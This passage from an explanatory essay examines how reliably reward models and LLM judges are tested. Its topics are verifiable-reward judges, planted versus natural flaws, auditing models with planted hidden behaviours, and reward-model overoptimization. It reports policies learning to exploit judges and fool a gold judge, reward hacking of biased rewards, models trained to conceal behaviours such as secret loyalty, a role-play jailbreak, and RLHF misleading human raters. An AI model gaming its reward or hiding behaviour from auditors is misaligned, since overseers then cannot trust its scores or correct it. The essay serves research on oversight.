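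The open-ended results also depend on LLM judges. The researchers used Qwen2-72B-Instruct for the main results and rescored three of the policies with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three policies ranked in the same order, but the chat-trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the win rate of the policy trained on mathematics with a checker fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained policy's lead probably doesn't come from one judge's preferences alone, but it could reflect a preference that both judges share with the reward model, and no people read the answers to check this. A preference for length is one possibility, since the chat-trained policy wrote longer answers, although it kept its lead when the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

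Developers can combine the two kinds of training. When the researchers trained a policy first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than after either stage alone. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 48.8%, lower than after chat training alone.

### Judges rewarded for right verdicts

Developers can apply verifiable-reward training to the judge itself. The judge reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. A program then rewards it if its choice matches a stored label.

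Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges of this kind to first sort each task by type. If a task involves mathematics, code or multi-step reasoning, the judge solves it and compares the two answers with its own solution. Otherwise, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. The judge learned first from reasoning written by stronger models, and then from a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't.

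The "verifiable" training data included thousands of pairs of programs and mathematics solutions, but also a general set of preference pairs, whose tasks are not necessarily checkable. For the preference pairs, the automatic check can verify only that the judge agrees with the label. If the label records someone's mistaken preference, training rewards the judge for repeating the mistake.

The RM-R1 judges, which include the small one that did so well on English creative writing, improved most on checkable questions. On RM-Bench, the best version scored 91.8% on mathematics and 74.1% on code, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models. The two largest RM-R1 judges had the highest average over three benchmarks, but that lead came from RM-Bench, which Chen and colleagues say demands the most reasoning of the three. On each of the other two, at least one older model did better.

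In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers to 5,000 mathematics prompts and 17,000 chat prompts. In each mathematics pair, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For chat, they had a language model alter the user's request and answer the altered version, so they knew which answer was worse without asking anyone. A judge earned a reward only if it chose the better answer whichever order the answers came in. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck both answers against it.

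Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges on both halves of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, so we can compare how much the judges improved at identifying correct answers with how much they improved at matching the votes of Chatbot Arena users. The table also includes versions of the same starting models that were trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, but not specifically as judges.

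| Judge | Correctness | Users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| J1 8B | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 70B | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 71.1% | 66.1% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |

The small J1 judge gained 4.5 points on correctness and 3.9 on votes. The large one gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on votes. With about 10,200 pairs in the votes test, 0.4 points is within the margin of error. Training on R1's reasoning produced the same pattern.

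For each point gained on checkable tasks, the small judge gained almost one point on votes, while the large judge gained almost none. A team that extrapolated from the small judge would have expected the large one to gain about six points on votes. One possible explanation is that the small model was barely better than guessing and had basic things to learn, such as reading both answers carefully, which help on any task. The large model could already do those things, so what it learned was more specific to problems with right answers. Another is that the large judge was already close to the highest possible score, since users disagree with each other. It still had a little room to improve, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0% on the same votes and one ordinary reward model scored 68.3%.

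Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 does better than DeepSeek-R1 on tasks that can't be verified. It does on the difficult chat and safety questions in the original RewardBench. But R1 did better by 1.7 points on the users' votes, which are more direct evidence of what readers prefer.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, extends this kind of training to mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, but it can't mark a written proof. The researchers had experts mark proofs as wrong, partly right or fully right, and rewarded a grader model for giving the same marks. A grader can give a bad proof the right mark while reporting a flaw that isn't there, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. They then used the grader as a reward model for a policy that writes proofs.

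This is closer to judging a research plan than anything else in this section, because the grader has to assess a whole argument. But the grader learned from expert marks on the same kind of work it went on to grade. This shows that developers can use expert marks to train on a task that only experts can check. To do the same for research plans, they would need experts who can tell which plans are good.

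### Do models have one notion of quality?

An optimist could argue that a language model already has one general notion of a good answer, picked up from everything it reads. On this view, training a reward model on any tasks with reliable labels, such as checkable ones, will teach it to apply that notion everywhere.

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning systems much smarter than people, came close to this view in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He argued that language models have already learned a lot about what people care about, and that the hard part is getting them to act on it. If researchers understood how models generalise, he said, they could supervise a reward model on easy tasks they were confident they could evaluate, then use it to train on harder ones. He added that nobody had yet shown this would work.

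Under his earlier plan, which did not rely on such generalisation, people would check a random sample of everything an AI system did, so that the tasks they checked would be typical of the ones they didn't. This would solve the sampling problem that makes doctors' biopsy figures misleading, but it requires people who can judge any task in the sample.

Leike gave one example of training that generalised and one of training that didn't. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, almost entirely in English, but it also followed instructions in other languages (although it sometimes answered a German request in English). ChatGPT had learned to refuse to help with crimes, but would help if the user framed the request as role play. Leike didn't know why the two cases differed.

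Filan objected that people can't extract from a model what nobody has written down. He had no precise account of how a superintelligent system should behave, so a model couldn't have learned one from his writing. Leike replied that a capable model could still predict how Filan would react to a given situation. This is plausible, but predicting whether people would approve of an answer is different from judging whether it is good. The two agree on nearly every easy problem, because people can see which answers are right, but they differ on plans that look good and would fail. Training on easy problems therefore can't determine which of the two a reward model learns.

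If there were one notion of quality and training brought it out, a model that got better at judging correctness should also get better at judging everything else. Some results fit this prediction. The small J1 judge improved at both, and the Skywork model learned a good deal about mathematics from preferences. More surprisingly, a probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on comparing numbers could also pick out malicious commands.

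Other results don't fit. In the tests that Whitehouse and colleagues report, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored higher than GPT-4o on correctness (71.3% against 57.6%) but slightly lower on agreement with users' votes (65.7% against 67.1%). The RM-R1 judges show a similar split. Chen and colleagues built them in three sizes, starting from either ordinary chat models or models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At every size, the judge with the reasoning background did better on RM-Bench but worse on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the smallest pair, it scored 2.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 11.3 points lower on RMB.

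A defender of the single notion could reply that users' votes don't measure quality. People vote for answers that flatter them or look well organised, so an excellent judge of quality might often disagree with them. This may well be right, and it would explain why better judges of correctness don't always predict votes better. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any disagreement on an open-ended task could be blamed on the voters. Showing that the judge was right and the voters were wrong would strengthen the reply, but that would require a task with a checkable answer.

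These results better fit a more modest hypothesis: judging programs and judging plans may share some skills, such as reading carefully, noticing contradictions and checking whether an answer does what the user asked. Training on checkable tasks would improve these shared skills, which would help a weak judge much more than a strong one. But each domain also needs its own knowledge, such as which experiments tend to fail, and a judge is unlikely to learn that from mathematics. If this is right, the better a judge already is at judging programs, the less we can learn about its judgement of plans from a further one-point gain in its score on programs.

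## Do planted flaws stand in for natural ones?

Malik and colleagues planted flaws for part of their benchmark, and a team can use the same method to test its reward model directly on research plans. For example, the team could take a plan for a drug trial, cut the number of patients from 400 to 40, and check whether the reward model lowers the plan's score.

With a test like this, the team has to assume that planted flaws resemble natural ones, instead of assuming that programs resemble plans. This is a weaker assumption, but it can still be false.

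### Estimating how many flaws remain

Software testers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many natural ones the programs contain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method in 1972, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*. The method is as reliable for written reports as it is for programs.

Suppose an editor plants 100 flaws in a long report and gives it to a reviewer who doesn't know where they are. The reviewer finds 80 of them, along with 20 natural flaws. If the reviewer finds 80% of natural flaws too, those 20 are 80% of the total. The report therefore had 25 natural flaws, and 5 remain. In general, if the reviewer finds $s$ of $S$ planted flaws and $n$ natural ones, the estimated number of natural flaws is

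$$\hat N = n \times \frac{S}{s}.$$

The reviewer might have been lucky or unlucky, so the estimate has a margin of error. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate this margin. In this example, a rough calculation puts the number of natural flaws between 20 and 30.

Now suppose the reviewer finds only 40% of natural flaws, because they are harder to spot than the planted ones. Then the report had 50 natural flaws and 30 remain, six times as many as the editor thinks. The editor can't tell the two cases apart, because in both the reviewer finds 80 planted flaws and 20 natural ones. The margin of error accounts for chance, but not for a difference in difficulty between planted and natural flaws.

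If $N$ is the true number of natural flaws, and $p_{\text{natural}}$ and $p_{\text{planted}}$ are the shares of each kind that the reviewer tends to find, the estimate will be close to

$$N \times \frac{p_{\text{natural}}}{p_{\text{planted}}},$$

which here is $50 \times 0.4/0.8 = 25$. So the method works only if the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds of flaw. This is the representativeness assumption again, except that the tested and untested cases are now flaws in the same document.

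The method also requires someone to confirm that the 20 natural flaws are flaws. A tester can often do this for a program by running the code. But an editor may have no way to tell which complaints about an essay are right, and a reviewer who complains about everything will then appear to have found many natural flaws.

### What software engineers found

Software engineers can compare artificial bugs with natural ones because developers eventually find and fix many natural bugs. The artificial bugs are usually mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small, automatically made change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. A set of tests catches a mutant if the original program passes every test and the mutant fails at least one.

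Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 natural bugs from the records of five Java programs. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it, to see whether adding that test also caught any more of the roughly 230,000 mutants they had made. If it did, they called the bug coupled to a mutant.

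The researchers found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants, leaving 95 bugs (27%) that were not. Better or additional kinds of mutant could have covered 32 of these. For the other 63, they could think of no suitable kind of small change. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm was wrong, and developers had to modify or rewrite it.

The 73% is also somewhat inflated, because some of the added tests ran parts of the program that the earlier tests had missed, and tests that run more code tend to catch more flaws of every kind. Of the added tests that ran new code, 94% caught additional mutants, compared with 59% of those that did not.

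Mutants were better for comparing sets of tests. A set that caught more mutants was generally more likely to catch the natural bug, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. A team could therefore use mutants to choose between two sets without knowing how many natural bugs the better one would miss.

A wrong algorithm is a bit like a research plan that takes the wrong approach to its question. Changing one number or sentence in a good plan rarely creates that kind of flaw, so a reward model could detect every small planted change and still approve plans whose whole approach is wrong.

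The study also used only natural bugs that developers had found and fixed, and that an automatic test could reproduce. No such comparison can include undiscovered bugs, which are the ones Mills's method is meant to count.

Artificial bugs were much worse stand-ins for natural ones in a study of fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) reported on eight fuzzers run for a total of more than 80 years of computing time. Three of the programs tested contained 204 injected bugs and at least 50 publicly known natural ones. The fuzzers found 155 of the injected bugs and none of the known natural ones. Mills's formula would have given an estimate of zero natural bugs in these programs.

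Part of this result comes from the setup. Most of the natural bugs were hard to notice without a memory-checking tool that the researchers hadn't switched on, and 17 of them could appear only under different settings. But the injected bugs were also in places that were easier to reach. The injection tool has to guarantee that each bug can cause a crash, so it puts bugs along a path the program takes on a known input. As a result, 172 of the 204 were at most one step from code the fuzzers typically reached within an hour.

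The natural bugs had also survived earlier searches. One of the three programs had been through years of continuous fuzzing, which had presumably removed the easy bugs. The same can happen with research plans. If a plan's writers and their colleagues have already corrected its obvious mistakes, an experimenter who plants new obvious ones will overestimate how well a reward model finds the mistakes that remain.

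Planted bugs aren't always easier to find than real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults. So an experimenter can't correct for the difference by lowering every detection rate measured on planted flaws.

According to Görz, Mathis and colleagues, the usual reasoning behind mutants (artificial bugs) is that if a set of tests fails to catch them, we should expect it to miss real bugs too. This reasoning runs in only one direction, so missing the planted bugs is more informative than catching them. That is a sensible way to read most tests with planted flaws, but it depends on how hard the flaws are to find. A reviewer who misses very subtle planted flaws might still catch most natural ones.

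### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI language model that reads an answer and comments on its problems. OpenAI used planted bugs both to train the model and to test it. The researchers wanted a method that would eventually work on open-ended tasks with no ground truth, but they began with code because it is easier there to tell whether a reported problem is real.

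Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered program three times and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once. They then rated several critiques of the program. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic.

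The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when given a description of a specific bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although the researchers measured this with GPT-4 instead of people.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested models' critiques on two sets of programs, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs that human raters had noticed during ChatGPT's ordinary training. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

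That drop could have occurred even if CriticGPT was just as good at finding natural bugs. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, since a person had already found each of them once. The human critiques may have been better on that set, and so harder to beat.

But the critic did specialise to some extent. Without the search procedure that the researchers added later, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers report that it learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, which was trained with more computing power, but it still beat a version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of training.

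So planted bugs were harder than natural ones for people, while the critic had learned to concentrate on the kinds of bug that people plant. The ratio in Mills's formula therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the flaws. A team that measures how much harder planted flaws are for human experts can't use that figure to correct a reward model's score.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

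This is good evidence that a critic trained to find bugs in code can find some flaws elsewhere, but the comparison between 24% and 6% exaggerates how much the critic contributed. The critic selected which answers went to the contractors in the first group, and its comments may have led some of them to mark down answers that were fine. The researchers acknowledge that it still invented a lot of bugs. The experiment also doesn't show how many flaws the critic missed, so it can't give an error rate for non-code tasks.

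The least encouraging test used natural errors in difficult competition programs. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times and used a test suite to find one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. An early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that these bugs were too hard for it, because finding a correct solution had taken far more computing power than writing a critique. Later critics may do better, but a team that had seen only the results on planted bugs wouldn't have expected the early critic to help so little.

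### Errors in reasoning and scientific papers

More recent work also suggests that planted errors are better for comparing methods than for measuring how well a method will do in practice. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that labels each reasoning step as true or false. In the main experiments, the researchers planted the errors. The paper reports that the method kept a strong lead over an alternative that learned from examples in its prompt when they tested it on mistakes a small language model had made on its own.

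Models can be much less accurate on natural errors than on planted ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained language models to recognise and correct injected errors in toy problems such as Sudoku. The Gemma and Llama models did more than 40 percentage points worse on errors that models made naturally than on injected ones. This may be an extreme case, because a model that has just made a mistake is probably prone to overlook it. A separate reward model might not share that weakness, though one built from the same language model could.

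Adding some harder, more realistic errors to the planted ones can help. *SAFE* (2026) trained a verifier to check the steps that language models take when they combine facts from several sources. Models that used the verifier did 2.9 points better on average when its training included hard cases as well as planted errors. The gain was 8.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest set of questions. *SAFE* concludes that planted errors cover many types of mistake but miss some of the more complex failures that occur in actual use.

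Scientific papers are closer to research plans, and they are a natural place to plant errors because no automatic checker exists for them. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes two studies that did this. In a 2023 experiment, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors. With so few papers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. Tyser and colleagues added common flaws to manuscripts and compared the review scores before and after. The scores responded to several kinds of flaw, including exaggerated claims, missing discussion of limitations and theoretical errors. A team would test a reward model for research plans in almost exactly the same way.

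*FLAWS* (2025) does this on a much larger scale. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, extracted claims from 623 papers and proposed more than 13,000 errors that would invalidate them. Later steps removed invalid errors and those that were too easy to find. The researchers used two models to check whether a model was better at finding errors it had planted itself. If it were, its score would partly measure how well it recognised the kinds of error it tends to produce.

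Such a benchmark still covers only errors that a language model can generate and describe. An experimenter can plant a mistake about a known fact but not about an unknown one, such as whether a new drug will reach the brain. The closest substitute is an old plan that seemed good at the time and then failed, if the experimenter can find one that the reward model's training data doesn't cover.

### Forced and unforced errors

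Frick and colleagues avoided planted errors, which they call "forced", because they think altering a good answer or changing the prompt biases both how errors look and how they occur. They preferred "unforced" errors, which a language model makes when trying to answer correctly, because those are the errors a reward model scores when developers use it to train a policy.

Planting a flaw can leave a trace, such as a sentence in a slightly different style, and a reward model could lower its score because of the trace rather than the flaw. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, which suggests that the alterations weren't obvious. Larger models did better, but they could have been noticing the bug, traces of the edit, or both. One way to separate these explanations would be to make harmless edits in the same style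 to other answers and check whether the reward model lowers their scores too.

But Frick and colleagues needed a checker to find the unforced errors they studied. Without one, a researcher can collect only the natural flaws that somebody has noticed, such as the bugs that ChatGPT's raters reported, and these tend to be obvious. Neither these flaws nor planted ones are representative of the flaws that remain.

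Planting flaws also lets the experimenter control their kind and severity. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, contains several categories of error, each marked as major or minor. For its hardest questions, a language model combined two or three errors from different categories in a single line of reasoning, placing them in different steps and varying their severity where possible. Finding many such combinations among natural errors might require a very large sample.

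This makes it possible to report a detection rate for each kind of flaw and then adjust for how common each kind is. Suppose a reward model catches 90% of planted arithmetic mistakes, 70% of unsupported claims and 20% of unsuitable methods (invented figures). If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 60%. If natural flaws are 10% arithmetic mistakes, 30% unsupported claims and 60% unsuitable methods, the expected rate is

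$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 70\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 42\%.$$

The team would need a reasonable estimate of the natural mix, for example from experts who had read a random sample of plans. It would also have to assume that a planted unsuitable method is about as hard to spot as a natural one. The adjustment can't account for kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant. Even so, three separate rates are more useful than the 60% average, because the 20% rate already shows where the reward model is weak.

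### Planting a bias in the model

Researchers can also plant a flaw in the reward model and see whether an auditor can find it without being told what it is. This tests methods for finding unwanted habits, such as a preference for long answers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in ordinary language models instead of reward models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. One method, inspired by a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, was to train the model on 40,000 made-up documents that described the behaviour. The other was to train it on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour.

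The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with various tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which had a third model write many openings for the audited model to complete.

However, that average depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the same tool, the auditor succeeded in 83% to 87% of investigations of models trained on documents, while the overall figure implies about 31% for models trained on demonstrations. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. A researcher who had tested only the models trained on documents would have thought the tool was much more effective.

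Natural biases in reward models come from ordinary training data rather than from either method, for example because the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones. Success on planted behaviours shows that an auditor can find that kind of behaviour when it is planted in that way. Whether it would find a natural bias depends on how similar that bias is to a planted one, both inside the model and in its verdicts, and AuditBench doesn't test this. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the main success rate doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a bias that isn't there.

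*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases directly in a reward. It added a bonus of known size for an irrelevant feature and recorded when the policy started to exploit it. Policies exploited larger bonuses sooner, but at every bonus size they took longer to discover features that had less to do with good performance on the task. So a bias's strength alone doesn't determine how easily a policy discovers it.

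Auditors have found biases that nobody planted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. It also found new biases, including a preference for the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers.

Researchers can check such a discovery without planting anything. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and identified six suspected biases. The researchers then trained three reward models to ignore such superficial cues. All three did better on two tests of bias, and their general accuracy stayed about the same. This is evidence that the suspected biases were real, but it doesn't show how many others the researchers missed, which is the number Mills wanted.

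Two auditors who work separately can also estimate how many biases remain unfound without planting any. Suppose the first finds 12 biases in a reward model, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the biases on the first list, so by Mills's reasoning the second list contains about half of all the biases, and the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different biases, so about 4 remain. But the estimate is too low when the same biases are easy for both auditors to find. A preference for length, for example, will probably be on both lists, while a subtle bias may be on neither.

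Automatic searches have a similar limit. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that separate chosen from rejected answers. When the researchers applied it to the pairs in *RewardBench 2*, it picked out length and formatting without being told to look for them. On the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features it tried was significant. The researchers note that they can't tell whether those answers contain no such signal or one their method can't express.

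## Does the test result still hold once a policy is trained against the reward model?

Training a policy against a reward model also searches for features that the reward model overrates, usually more thoroughly than an auditor does. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the reward model is wrong about them. A reward model can therefore pass a fair test and still give poor results when used for training, even if the prompts and the standard of quality stay the same.

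### A flaw too rare for the test

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the research plans a policy writes relies on a pilot study that never took place, and that the reward model scores these plans above all others but judges the rest perfectly. A team tests the reward model on 500 plans, arranged in 250 pairs. The chance that none of the plans has the flaw is $0.999^{500}$, or 61%. If one does, the reward model gets one pair wrong and its accuracy is 99.6%.

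The team then uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling. The reward model will pick a flawed plan whenever at least one of the n plans is flawed, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. That is 1.6% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write flawed plans almost every time.

It also matters whether the reward model scores a plan too high or too low. If it had instead given its lowest scores to 1 in 1,000 good plans, best-of-n sampling would be barely affected, because there would nearly always be another good plan to pick. Pairwise accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally.

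### Why a low error rate doesn't guarantee a good policy

Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of answer at most n times as common, because the selected answer has to be among the n drawn. To guarantee that best-of-1,000 returns a flawed plan no more than 1% of the time, the team would need to know that at most 1 plan in 100,000 has the flaw. To be 95% sure of that, they would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen plans and find the flaw in none of them.

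Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Suppose sound plans are worth 0.8, weak plans 0.3, and plans with an invented pilot study 0. The untrained policy writes sound and weak plans equally often, and 1 in 1,000 of its plans has an invented study. The reward model scores the sound and weak plans correctly but gives plans with an invented study a score of 1. Its average error on the untrained policy's plans is only 0.001, and those plans are worth about 0.55 on average. But the policy with the highest possible score writes only plans with invented studies, which are worth 0.

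If only one plan in a million had an invented study, the average error would be a thousand times smaller and the highest-scoring policy would be the same. So unless the average error is zero, it can't by itself guarantee that unlimited training will improve the policy. A guarantee also needs a limit on how much more common training can make the rare answers. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues takes the target domain as given, but here training creates it, and tends to produce one where the reward model is wrong.

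*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023. Under certain assumptions, a reward model fitted in the standard way gets closer to the true scores as the number of comparisons grows, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the reward model, which lowers scores where the comparisons leave more doubt, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

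### How true quality rises and then falls

These examples show what can happen, but not how often. To find out, researchers have to track true quality throughout training, and collecting enough human judgements to do that would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people, and later gold-judge experiments follow its design.

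The researchers' gold judge had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold judge.

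They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy favours answers that it used to give rarely. For best-of-n sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold judge's average score followed

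$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The untrained policy scores zero. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

In best-of-n sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (invented values), quality peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 3$, or the best of about 22,000, quality falls to 0.75. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a team that saw only that score would think the extra searching had helped.

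Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The researchers connect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with different kinds of mistake. If a reward model's errors were bell-shaped random noise unrelated to quality, picking answers with high scores would partly mean picking those whose errors had raised their scores. Quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

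An ordinary test can measure the random noise, but it contains few of the unusual answers that cause the fall. It may still help predict the fall. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss (the training penalty) on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. But all their reward models learned from the same gold judge in the same way, so the pattern may not extend to reward models built differently.

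The gold judge is also an imperfect substitute for human labellers. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. The gold judge's labels can't be wrong in this way, because the experimenters define them as correct. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that different reward models may make similar mistakes. The gold judge and the small reward models in their experiment all used GPT-3's architecture, so the gold judge may have been easier for the small models to imitate than people would be. The researchers also warn that their curves might not hold for policies that can actively manipulate a reward model.

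### A gold judge that failed too

Four years later, a small policy did learn to exploit its gold judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores.

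Some of these judges gave a score at once. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned in writing first. The researchers trained most of the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then rewarded them for matching its scores. For comparison, they trained two others with the reward alone.

Before training, the reasoning judges generally agreed with the gold judge more than the non-reasoning judges did. Training raised agreement for both types and made the difference between them much smaller. A developer looking at these results might have picked whichever judge was cheapest to run.

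The researchers then used the judges to train policies, starting from three small language models and training for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the highest possible score from the judge used in training, but their scores from the gold judge on 1,000 new prompts were not consistently as high. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and how the gold judge's scores for the resulting policies changed.

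| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores at once | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, scores at once with a scoring guide | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasons, trained by reward alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons, trained by reward alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasons, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasons, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

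Agreement didn't predict how good the trained policies would be. According to the gold judge, policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement collapsed in quality, while those trained against a judge almost four points lower did very well. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but the quality of their policies moved in opposite directions. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones led to a higher peak in quality and a later decline, much as Gao and colleagues had found, but none prevented the decline.

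When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies the gold judge rated highly had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of responding well to the prompts. The gold judge's scores alone would have made the reasoning judges look successful. The policy the researchers examined most closely, built on Llama 3.1 8B, consistently exploited these weaknesses in the about 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already included checking for answers crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

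A second judge, GPT-4.1, also failed to catch the strategy. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the same policy scored 89.6%, ahead of the far larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses. Both judges date from 2025, and later ones may catch this strategy, but a policy trained against a later judge could find another.

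Only some of the policies fooled the gold judge, perhaps because only some were trained against judges that had learned to reason like it. Such a judge has probably learned the gold judge's errors too, so a policy that exploits those errors will fool both. Resemblance to the gold judge may also explain which judges did best in the creative-writing experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

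A falling gold score is good evidence that a policy has got worse, but a rising one is ambiguous. The policy may have improved, or it may have learned to fool both the reward model and the stand-in for ground truth that produces the gold score. Liu and colleagues could tell which had happened by reading the answers, which were recognizably bad. With code, unit tests could have shown this without anyone reading the programs.

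### What happens to human judges

People might not notice if a policy learned subtler ways to look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two kinds of task with hidden answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other, a policy wrote a program. People had ten minutes to judge whether it worked and could run it on their own inputs.

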